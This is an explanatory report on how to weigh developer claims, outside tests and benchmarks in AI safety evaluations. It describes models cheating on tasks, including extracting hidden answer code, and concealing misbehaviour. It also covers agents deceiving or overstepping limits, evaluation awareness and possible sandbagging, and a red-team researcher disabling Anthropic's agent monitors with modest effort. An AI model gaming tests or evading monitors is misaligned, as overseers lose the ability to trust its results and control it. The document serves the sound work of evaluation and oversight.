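# Weighting Inputs of Varying Credibility in AI Safety Evaluation Reports

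## What an AI safety evaluation report is built from

In an AI safety evaluation report, a company, a government institute or an independent organisation assesses how much harm an AI model could do and how well its safeguards would hold. Most reports cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, and a few severe risks: help in making chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI systems that escape human control, and AI that speeds up the development of more capable AI. Developers use the results to decide whether a model is ready for release and which safeguards it needs. Outsiders have had few other sources of information. Details about the technology and its risks have come primarily from the companies, according to an Associated Press story carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

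The evidence in an AI safety evaluation report varies in credibility. The same page can include a company's assurance about its own product and a score from a test that any laboratory could rerun. Weighting these inputs means deciding how much each should affect the conclusion, and labels let the reader see that decision.

### The main kinds of report

The most familiar kind is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives results from the company's pre-release tests, including tests of chemical and biological weapons capability, automated AI research and serious misalignment (a model pursuing ends that its developer did not intend). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers similar topics, with separate headings for the evaluations used to assess particular capability levels and for "additional informational assessments".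 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 concerns a single underlying model released in two forms with different safeguards. A result for one form may not hold for the other, so readers need to check which product a result describes.

A risk report also comes from the developer, but it is mainly an argument about how much risk the company's models pose. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined the argument and did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

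METR's document is an outside review, and its evidence depends heavily on what the developer provides. For an earlier review, METR (2025) received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and spoken answers in interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also lists material from an earlier review, including a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages missing from the public version of the document then under review. Reviewers can accept a developer's conclusion but dispute part of the reasoning behind it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August 2026 risk report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed an early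 warning threshold.

Some outside bodies also make their own assessments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before and after release.

A multi-source synthesis pools findings from other sources. Expert panels often write these for governments, as with the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post from before February 2025, the AI Security Institute said that report helped it decide which risks to classify as critical.

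### The inputs and who stands behind them

All these reports use mostly the same inputs. The table shows who produces each input, who could check it, and what interests might bias it.

| Input | Who produces it | Who could check it | Producer's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer claim | The company that built the model | Usually only its own staff | Sales, investment, reputation, lighter regulation |
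| Internal test | The developer's evaluation team | Outsiders with the test materials and the same model version; otherwise a reviewer who sees the records | As above, plus a launch date to meet |
| Staff survey | The developer's employees | Anyone with the questions and answers can check the tally, but not the impressions behind it | Equity, loyalty, enthusiasm for tools they helped to build |
| Third-party test | A government institute, nonprofit or testing firm | Other testers, if they have the method and the model; the developer | Future access or contracts, standing in the field |
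| Preprint | Researchers in universities, companies or nonprofits | Any skilled reader, more fully where the authors release data and code | Priority, careers, sometimes an employer's product |
| Peer-reviewed paper | The same researchers | The same readers, after specialists have examined the manuscript | The same, plus a journal's taste for novelty |
| Incident report | The company involved, the victim or an outside investigator | Whoever holds the logs | Limiting blame; for an investigator, continued cooperation |
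| Expert judgement | Specialists in the field at issue | Other specialists with the same material | Professional standing, fees, positions already taken in public |

Developer claims are the hardest of these to check, partly because of how companies word them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, judged companies' claims about loss of control too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Companies also have good reasons to withhold some of the information behind their claims. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two: some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. But readers outside the company can't tell whether a claim rests on evidence withheld for good reason or on no evidence at all.

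Staff surveys can differ widely from an outside evaluator's estimate. In the second half of 2026, METR spent about eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff had answered with little effort and because a gain for one person does not amount to the same gain for the whole company. Employees could therefore have answered honestly and still given a poor measure of the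 company's speedup.

Third-party testers have interests of their own, though not the developer's stake in the product. One of Anthropic's conditions for independence is that the tester hold no equity in the company it evaluates. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but discloses on its *Featured Research* page that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens, the units companies use to meter model use. Gray Swan (2026), a security company, privately evaluates models for AI laboratories and also publishes test results on their models. It states that it funds the public work itself, keeps full editorial control and has a conflict-of-interest policy. These assurances are welcome, but they come from the company's own press release.

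Control over publication matters as much as money. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that researchers worry leading laboratories could sway outside reviews by restricting publication and controlling access. Anthropic's October 2026 arrangements have three levels. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing a TechCrunch story, reported that evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level do not need permission, and METR, the only evaluator at the top level, has nearly the same access as an employee. A safety report could call a model "independently tested" whichever level its evaluator had.

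Authors post preprints themselves, whereas journals and conferences accept peer-reviewed papers after other specialists have criticised them. These reviewers read about the work but seldom repeat it, so they are better at catching a muddled method than false data. Review also takes time, and a model can be out of use before the paper about it appears.

An incident report has an advantage over every test because it describes something a system did outside the conditions its operators intended. However, a single incident doesn't show how often the behavior occurs, and the company that holds the evidence is often the one with the most to lose from it.

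Some of the numbers in a report are expert judgements. The commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a biology exercise in which teams worked on research scenarios with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. No submission to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic then had to judge whether these estimates and scores crossed a risk threshold, and thezvi complained that it was unclear what higher number would have done so.

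### From an unchecked claim to a test that others can repeat

A test result is only a claim unless the producer discloses enough for a second team to repeat the test and see whether it gets the same answer. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), sets a minimum: the purpose of the evaluation and the uses it applies to, the method, the exact model and settings, the limitations and statistical uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. Each omission removes a way to find mistakes. If an AI model graded the answers, for example, a reader needs to know which version was used, what instructions it received, and how many of its grades a person checked.

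Some evaluation material should not be published. ISED recommends withholding working methods for getting past safeguards and questions about making weapons. It also recommends keeping part of any benchmark (a standard set of test questions) private, because published questions end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well without having the skill. Evaluators can still explain how they built and validated the test, and can share the sensitive parts with a trusted body.

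An outside party can check a test that is closed to the public, and the public then gets the checker's judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions. METR described the important redactions, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they cannot weigh it for themselves.

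### Four questions behind the word "reliable"

Suppose a developer, Company A, launches a model with the statement "our tests found no dangerous capability". A report writer wants to know whether the model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Calling the statement "reliable" would combine four judgements that may well differ.

**Is the source trustworthy?** Company A employs competent testers and has published unwelcome results before, but it profits from the launch. The writer decides that the company is fairly trustworthy and probably ran the tests and reported them honestly.

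**Was the finding soundly obtained?** The writer asks and learns that the model failed all 30 of the tasks it attempted. Thirty is a small sample, so Company A's finding is weaker than it sounds, though no one has been dishonest. If the tasks are alike and independent, and the model's true success rate is *p*, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5% only when *p* reaches about 9.5%. A model that succeeds once in every twelve attempts would still fail all 30 about 7% of the time. ISED gives a similar example with a higher score, in which 83 right answers out of 100 are compatible with a success rate of 74% to 89% on similar questions.

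**Does the evidence bear on the claim?** The 30 tasks were written questions about virology. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes tests of what a model can produce from tests of what people can do with it, and notes that most measures of either kind are proxies for the real risk. An uplift study, which compares people working with and without the model, would address the writer's question more directly. Even then, the link is loose. CSET cites a study of biological attack planning in which participants' expertise was more likely to affect their success than access to a language model. Evaluators use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it claims to measure, and external validity for whether its conditions match those of actual use. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports an example of poor construct validity,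 in which a model that refuses every question about suicide could score well on a test that counts refusals while giving no support to a person in crisis.

The writer's confidence in the final conclusion depends on the other evidence. If a careful outside uplift study found that the same model gave novices no advantage, the writer might be fairly sure that the risk is low, although Company A's statement would have contributed little. If the statement is the only evidence, the writer should be unsure, even if the company is honest.

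A finding can also be sound when its source is poor. For example, a developer with a record of misleading the public might release its questions, code and model version, and three unconnected laboratories might obtain the same scores.

### Elicitation and the meaning of a negative result

Company A's statement has a further gap, which concerns how hard the testers tried. Elicitation is the effort that goes into getting a model to show what it can do. The AI Security Institute names five methods:

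- wording the prompts well;
- adjusting settings such as temperature, which governs how varied the outputs are;
- fine-tuning, or extra training on the kind of task in question;
- getting past the safeguards that make a model refuse;
- scaffolding, which means software around the model that lets it use tools, search the internet or make repeated attempts.

Success in a test is fairly direct evidence of ability, provided the model had not already seen the answers. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers did not draw it out, or that the safeguards blocked an answer a determined user could obtain. If Company A's staff spent an afternoon typing simple questions into the finished product, their result gives little idea of what a well-resourced group could achieve in six months with its own tools.

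For this reason, the AI Security Institute asks developers for a version of the model without its trained tendency to refuse, the means to switch safeguards off, and access to fine-tuning. It also sorts its tests by effort. Light, automated tests take a few days and give low confidence that they have reached the model's full ability. The most demanding tests take several weeks and use expert testers and, in some cases, uplift studies. Even so, the institute wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to extract nearly all that a motivated actor could. Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability if testers tune their methods on the tasks they later use for scoring, so the institute keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

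*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 outside critique of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argues that the companies under-elicited their models' capabilities, and so underestimated them, and shared too little for outsiders to tell by how much. An unknown shortfall is worse than a known one because no margin of error accounts for it. The 9.5% in Company A's case allows for luck in 30 attempts under one set-up, but not for the possibility that a better set-up would have found more.

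More effort may not settle the matter if a model can recognise a test. The institute had already raised the related concern that manipulation might make future systems fail particular evaluation tasks, so that the results would misrepresent their underlying abilities. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. This awareness does not prove that a model held anything back, but it means that a report writer who relies on a negative result needs to know whether the testers looked for deliberate underperformance. The writer also needs to know which version they tested, with which safeguards and tools, and for how long.

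## How far developers' tests, outside tests and published benchmarks can be relied on

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 only partly supports weighting results by type of source, with every developer's test marked down by a fixed amount and outside tests and published benchmarks taken at face value. Developers disclose less about their tests than outsiders do, but outside tests and respected public benchmarks have also produced badly misleading numbers.

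### Who reports results, and how often they agree

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected 101,955 publicly reported results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks for a website that shows, among other things, who reported each score. By June 2026 the collection held 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark. In 98.2% of them, only one party had reported a result, so readers could not compare it with anyone else's.

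When only one party reports a model's score on a benchmark, that party is usually not the developer. On MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of general knowledge and reasoning, 383 of 401 models had scores only from outsiders and 6 had scores only from their developers. Across the whole collection, developer-only reporting was most common for agentic benchmarks, which set multi-step tasks (15.1%), and for general ones (12.5%). For safety benchmarks it was 0.8%, but this offers limited reassurance because the collection covers public results on named benchmarks. Many of the tests in a system card are private exercises that no outsider could run, so they would not appear in the collection.

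When several organisations scored the same model on the same metric, they often disagreed. The gap exceeded the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of the 181 groups of such scores (51.9%). The paper also reports that 7.2% of all model-benchmark pairs, roughly 900, had more than one reporter, but presumably many of these had no metric that two parties had both scored. Anyone who quotes the 51.9% should therefore also say that it comes from 181 groups.

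A gap between two scores does not show that either reporter was biased. GPT-5's reported scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, range from 84.7% to 98.9%, and organisations that had no part in building the model reported both extremes. On MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Neither made Llama, and they may have tested different models, since Llama 3.2 is a family of models in several sizes. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their system for matching names can confuse distinct benchmarks and so inflate disagreement.

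Their threshold also doesn't account for chance. Suppose two testers each draw 100 questions at random from the same large pool and give them to a model that would get 80% of the pool right. Their scores will differ by more than five points about a third of the time, even if neither tester makes a mistake.

The figures on disclosure make a fairer comparison because they cover the same models on the same benchmarks. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The developers' entries filled in 0.0% of the basic fields needed to rerun the test, compared with 16.6% for the outsiders' entries. For most benchmarks, these fields are only the temperature and the maximum length of the model's output. Some of the difference may come from how results reached the database, since testing software can export its settings automatically, while a launch announcement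 often contains little more than a score. But the outsiders' entries also left most of the fields empty, so a reader who wants to repeat a test will usually lack the details, whoever ran it.

### Choosing which score to publish

A developer that reports only some of its tests can give a misleading overall picture even if every number it publishes is accurate. The best-documented example comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes on which of two anonymous answers is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some developers had tested several unreleased versions of a model on the site and published only the score of the version they chose to release. Meta had tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

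Testing many versions raises the best score even if none of them is better than the rest. Each measured score is the version's true strength plus some chance error. If *N* equally good versions have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the highest of their scores will on average exceed the true value by:

- 0.56σ for two versions;
- 1.54σ for ten;
- about 2σ for 27.

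The Arena scores in the study had margins of error of around ±20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10 points. The best of 27 identical versions would then gain about 20 points from luck alone.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four models from other developers ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

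LMArena, which operates the site, disputed much of this. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it points out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so their scores are not evidence of a real difference. That is correct, but a developer who can publish the 1069 and drop the 1052 still benefits from the noise. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, complained that the operator's first reply did not address unpublished scores.

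LMArena has a stronger case on the size of the effect. The result of the researchers' simulation depends on how widely they assumed the versions would vary, and their paper gives two figures that are hard to reconcile, a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes come in. New votes would remove the effect of luck, but not the advantage of having picked the version that best suits the voters. LMArena considers this a legitimate use of the site because it helps developers find their best model. Both sides have a stake in the argument, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and, as the paper discloses, several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models.

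LMArena also said that any developer may test several versions. It said it would mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if more than ten versions had run in parallel.

In a safety report, the selection can work in the opposite direction. A company that wants to show its model is not dangerous benefits from publishing the lowest of several scores, or from leaving out the one test the model did well on. A report writer should ask how many versions, prompts and tests the company tried, and should give the published score less weight if the company refuses to answer.

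### One model, two set-ups

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an AI system has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores came from different harnesses, the software that shows the model the game and passes back its moves. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, as OpenAI designed it to do.

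ARC Prize ran both tests, so a difference in testers can't explain the 37-point gap. The gap is also much larger than the effect of some settings that look more important, such as reasoning effort. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter, well above its best result at any effort level through the Standard harness.

The Standard harness is useful for comparing different companies' models under equal conditions, and the adapter for measuring a model together with the features its maker built for it. ARC Prize now reports both scores with labels, but the labels are easily lost when the scores are repeated. OpenAI's launch post for Astra gives the 99.9% adapter score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how that figure spread in comparison with the 7.8% that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. TNW,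 a technology news site, admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison without noting that the harnesses differed. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

A harness that treats all models equally may be a bad way to find out what any one of them can do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official test measured GPT-5.6 Sol's ability poorly. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest material once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to keep working out each game again with less and less of its own history. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead of cutting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

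This is an interested party's account of its own product, and it covers only the public games. ARC Prize's later results with Astra support it, showing a large gain from the same two features. Anyone who took 13.3% as the limit of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability would have underestimated it by nearly a factor of three.

OpenAI looked for the missing settings because a low score on a puzzle benchmark was embarrassing. A low score on a test of whether a model can help make a weapon lets the launch go ahead, so the company has much less commercial reason to check whether two overlooked settings are lowering the score. Evidence of serious elicitation therefore matters most for the results that developers are happiest to see.

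### What outside testers can measure and see

Outside testers can also fail to get a usable measurement. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted such attempts.

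| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

All three estimates come from one set of test runs. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and there were few long tasks to begin with. When METR (2026) enlarged its test suite in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more. METR did not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement, so a report that quoted only the first and attributed it to METR would make it seem more reliable than METR considered it to be.

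METR nevertheless concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and development. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is reasonable, but only partly independent of the developer. A report writer who listed OpenAI's benchmark scores and METR's judgement as two separate pieces of evidence would count some of the same evidence twice.

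Limited access also restricts what outside testers can find. With black-box access, they can send a model inputs and read its outputs, but cannot inspect its inner workings, its training or the company's records of how it has behaved. OpenAI gave METR somewhat more access than this. It let METR use a "railfree" version of the model as well as the final one, showed it the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out before answering) and told it about some internal incidents.

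METR had seen the model cheat and conceal misbehaviour fairly openly. It found this partly reassuring, because a company that notices such things would probably notice worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to escape detection. A well-behaved model and one that hides its misbehaviour well can produce the same outputs, and METR wrote that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot tell them apart, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

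Testers without special arrangements cannot test a model as it was before its developer added safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, wanted to measure several models' knowledge of dangerous chemistry at that stage but had access only to the finished products. They therefore asked these products chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal, then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, answered at least 70% of the mild questions correctly and complied with half of the dangerous requests. The compliance rate is a direct test of the safeguards, but the score on the mild questions is only an indirect measure of what the model could do without them.

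For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR disclosed the same terms for its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR says the review was meant to catch confidential information and did not lead it to change any conclusions. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

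METR deserves credit for stating this plainly. But under this arrangement, readers see only the evaluations that a developer allowed to appear, much as they would on a leaderboard with private entries. Even if OpenAI has never blocked an evaluation, a report should record that it could have.

### Errors in published benchmarks

A great advantage of public benchmarks is that anyone can check them for mistakes. In 2026, several people checked and found far more mistakes than most users had assumed.

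SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects. A model must fix a reported fault, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI created this version in 2024 as a cleaner edition of an older benchmark, with three software engineers reviewing each problem, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had often failed to solve. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned.

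The 59.4% applies only to the hard cases that OpenAI selected. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If a model could solve none of those honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Differences between the top models could therefore have had little to do with skill.

A second fault pushed scores up. The problems come from public code that developers use for training, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes. So the benchmark understated some abilities and overstated others, and nobody could tell from a score how far the two errors offset each other.

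The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to retire the benchmark, because a contaminated test can make rivals look better. But OpenAI was criticising a benchmark it had helped to make, included its own models among the contaminated ones, and published specific examples that any programmer can check.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had also moved its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro, and its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* says the change gives a clearer signal of advanced coding ability. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. A mainly automated review had found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken (27.4%), while human engineers put the number at 249 (34.1%).

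The best models were by then passing 80.3% of the tasks. That is more than the share of tasks that weren't broken, so they must have passed some broken ones. Some of these tasks had tests lax enough to accept an incomplete fix. On others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or already known it. Such passes are hard to interpret, and the overall percentage doesn't show how many there are.

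Something similar happened with FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI with support from OpenAI. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems, but in May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The corrected version came out in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that 42% of the problems had contained errors. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's posts, reports that the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly the same.

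If a benchmark's errors affect all models about equally, a safety report's claim that one model is better than another may still hold. A claim that a model falls below a danger threshold is less reliable, because it depends on the score itself, and in this case the faulty problems had been lowering the scores. A writer assessing such a claim should find out whether anyone has audited the benchmark and whether the score predates the corrections.

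### The evidence on sponsorship in medicine

Medical researchers have measured the effect of a source's stake in the result much more directly. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a Cochrane review, pooled research that compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the studies with other funding reported that the product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of the sponsored studies did.

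The usual quality checks did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of them, and somewhat better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers unaware of who received which treatment). A sponsor can run a careful trial and still tilt the result, for instance by comparing its drug with a weak alternative or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. AI developers have similar choices when they pick a harness or decide which of 27 versions to make public, and checking only whether a test was carefully run would miss both choices.

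Applying the 1.27 to AI would be a mistake, though. A drug company nearly always wants its product to show an effect, whereas an AI developer wants a high score for coding and a low one for weapons, so no single correction could suit both. There is also far less data to pool. The 180 pairs in the Evaluation Cards collection are a start, but a proper estimate would require developers and outsiders to test the same version of a model in the same set-up, with a record of which of them scored it higher.

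It would also need unpublished results. Medical researchers can look for those in public registries, where sponsors list trials before the results are known. Reuel and colleagues included a field for a link to a plan registered in advance, and found it empty for all 635 AI benchmarks.

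## What current reports tell readers about their sources

Readers can adjust for a weak source, or one with a stake in the findings, only if the report identifies it. The best-known assessments of 2026 all identify such sources to some extent. But most of their labels describe where evidence came from or what a company removed, so readers still have to decide how much to trust the evidence presented.

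### Asterisks in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence on general-purpose AI that appeared before December 2025. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, but the writing team had full discretion over the content.

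The report's only formal label for its sources is an asterisk, which marks any reference that was published by a for-profit AI company or has more than half of its authors at such a company. The asterisk appears beside the citation in the text and in the reference list, so someone who reads that Meta uses threat modelling (working out in advance how people might misuse a model) can see immediately that the claim comes from industry.

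The asterisk marks only commercial ties, and only coarsely. A product announcement from Midjourney, which makes an image generator, gets the same asterisk as a research paper from Google. A paper with two company authors out of four gets no asterisk unless the company published it, and a university study that a developer paid for gets none.

The compilers also applied the rule unevenly. Three well-known papers have no asterisk although they fit the definition:

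- the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, whose authors mostly worked at Google;
- OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions with human feedback;
- the AlphaFold 3 paper on predicting the structure of biological molecules, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs.

All three appeared in a journal or in conference proceedings. The definition of the asterisk makes no exception for peer-reviewed work, but perhaps the compilers thought that peer review made the mark unnecessary. Readers who assume that a source without an asterisk is independent will sometimes be wrong.

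Citations in the text don't show which papers are preprints. Only the reference list shows where each paper appeared, so a reader has to look up the entry to learn whether specialists reviewed the work.

Bengio and colleagues describe the strength of evidence in ordinary words. In their introduction, they call the evidence base uneven. They write that there is now "robust empirical evidence" of harms from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities, while the evidence on risks from future capabilities comes from modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. They also list gaps for future research in each section. Neither the introduction nor the account of how the team worked defines a scale of confidence, so two chapter teams could use "robust" and "limited" differently.

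Attribution in ordinary words is also easy to lose. The list of key developments cites AI companies' own security analyses for the claim that hostile groups, some linked to states, use AI in cyberattacks. Two pages later, the executive summary states flatly that criminal groups and state-associated attackers are actively using general-purpose AI. The claim may well be true, but someone who reads only the summary, as many officials will, doesn't learn that it rests partly on the companies' own analyses.

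Bengio and colleagues are franker about company claims in general. They write that developers keep to themselves much of what they know about problems in training and results on internal tests. Even with full disclosure, outsiders could not repeat everything, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and companies run internal systems more capable than any they sell. In the chapter on risk management, Bengio and colleagues add that there is no established way to validate a developer's pre-release decision that a risk is acceptable.

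### Redactions in METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's pilot assessment, which covered four weeks from 16 February 2026, relied on evidence that no reader could obtain. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chain of thought. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report.

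The companies could not veto that report, but they could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR states at the top of the report that, except where the text notes otherwise, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". This works somewhat like an auditor's opinion on a set of accounts, because readers who cannot see the redacted material learn that someone who has seen it does not think it would change the conclusions.

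The report may omit a lot despite this statement, because METR noted a redaction only when it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgement. It acknowledges that companies removed a number of interesting details that supported key claims, and that these removals did not lead it to qualify the statement. In its later assessment of AI research at Anthropic, by contrast, METR disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A reader who compares the two disclosures can tell that the later report is much harder to check from outside.

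A statement about redactions also can't cover companies that dropped out. Any participant could silently leave the pilot before approving the release of any information. Readers know that four companies stayed, but not whether any others withdrew.

The statement does not cover METR's own restraint, though METR discloses it elsewhere in the summary. METR depends on good working relationships with the companies, so it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. Leaving out claims one can't defend is ordinary good practice, but the absence of criticism of a company does not mean that METR found nothing to criticise.

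METR's *Progress Report* (2026) includes a table that lists the kinds of evidence behind each of the assessment's main findings. The table separates tests and experiments from information provided by the companies.

| Finding | Tests and experiments | Information from the companies | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents could complete some software projects that take experts days or weeks, but were weaker at strategy and stealth | Six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended tasks | How the companies used agents internally | Public information on real-world performance |
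| Agents on hard tasks routinely deceived or overstepped limits to finish, or appear to finish | Cheating in METR's own tests | Incidents reported privately, training incentives, companies' own experiments | Incidents in system cards and other public reports |
| Monitoring the models' written reasoning was likely to work | Four benchmarks without written reasoning, experiments on misleading reasoning, an attempt to defeat Anthropic's monitors | How the models were built and monitored, and statements about their training | None listed |

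This is close to what a report writer needs, since it shows which findings would be weakened most if a company had been wrong or dishonest. The finding about monitoring depends on the companies more than the finding about software projects does, because it relies partly on their statements that they did not intentionally train the models' reasoning to look legible. Such training might make the written reasoning look clear even if it did not reflect how the model reached its answer. METR's experiments also provide evidence on this question, but outsiders cannot directly check the statements about training.

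The attempt to defeat the monitors is much stronger evidence, though it concerns only one company. METR placed a staff member inside Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of its system for monitoring AI agents. Playing the role of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR concluded that current models would still find this very hard, because monitors that could read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have detected the plan almost at once.

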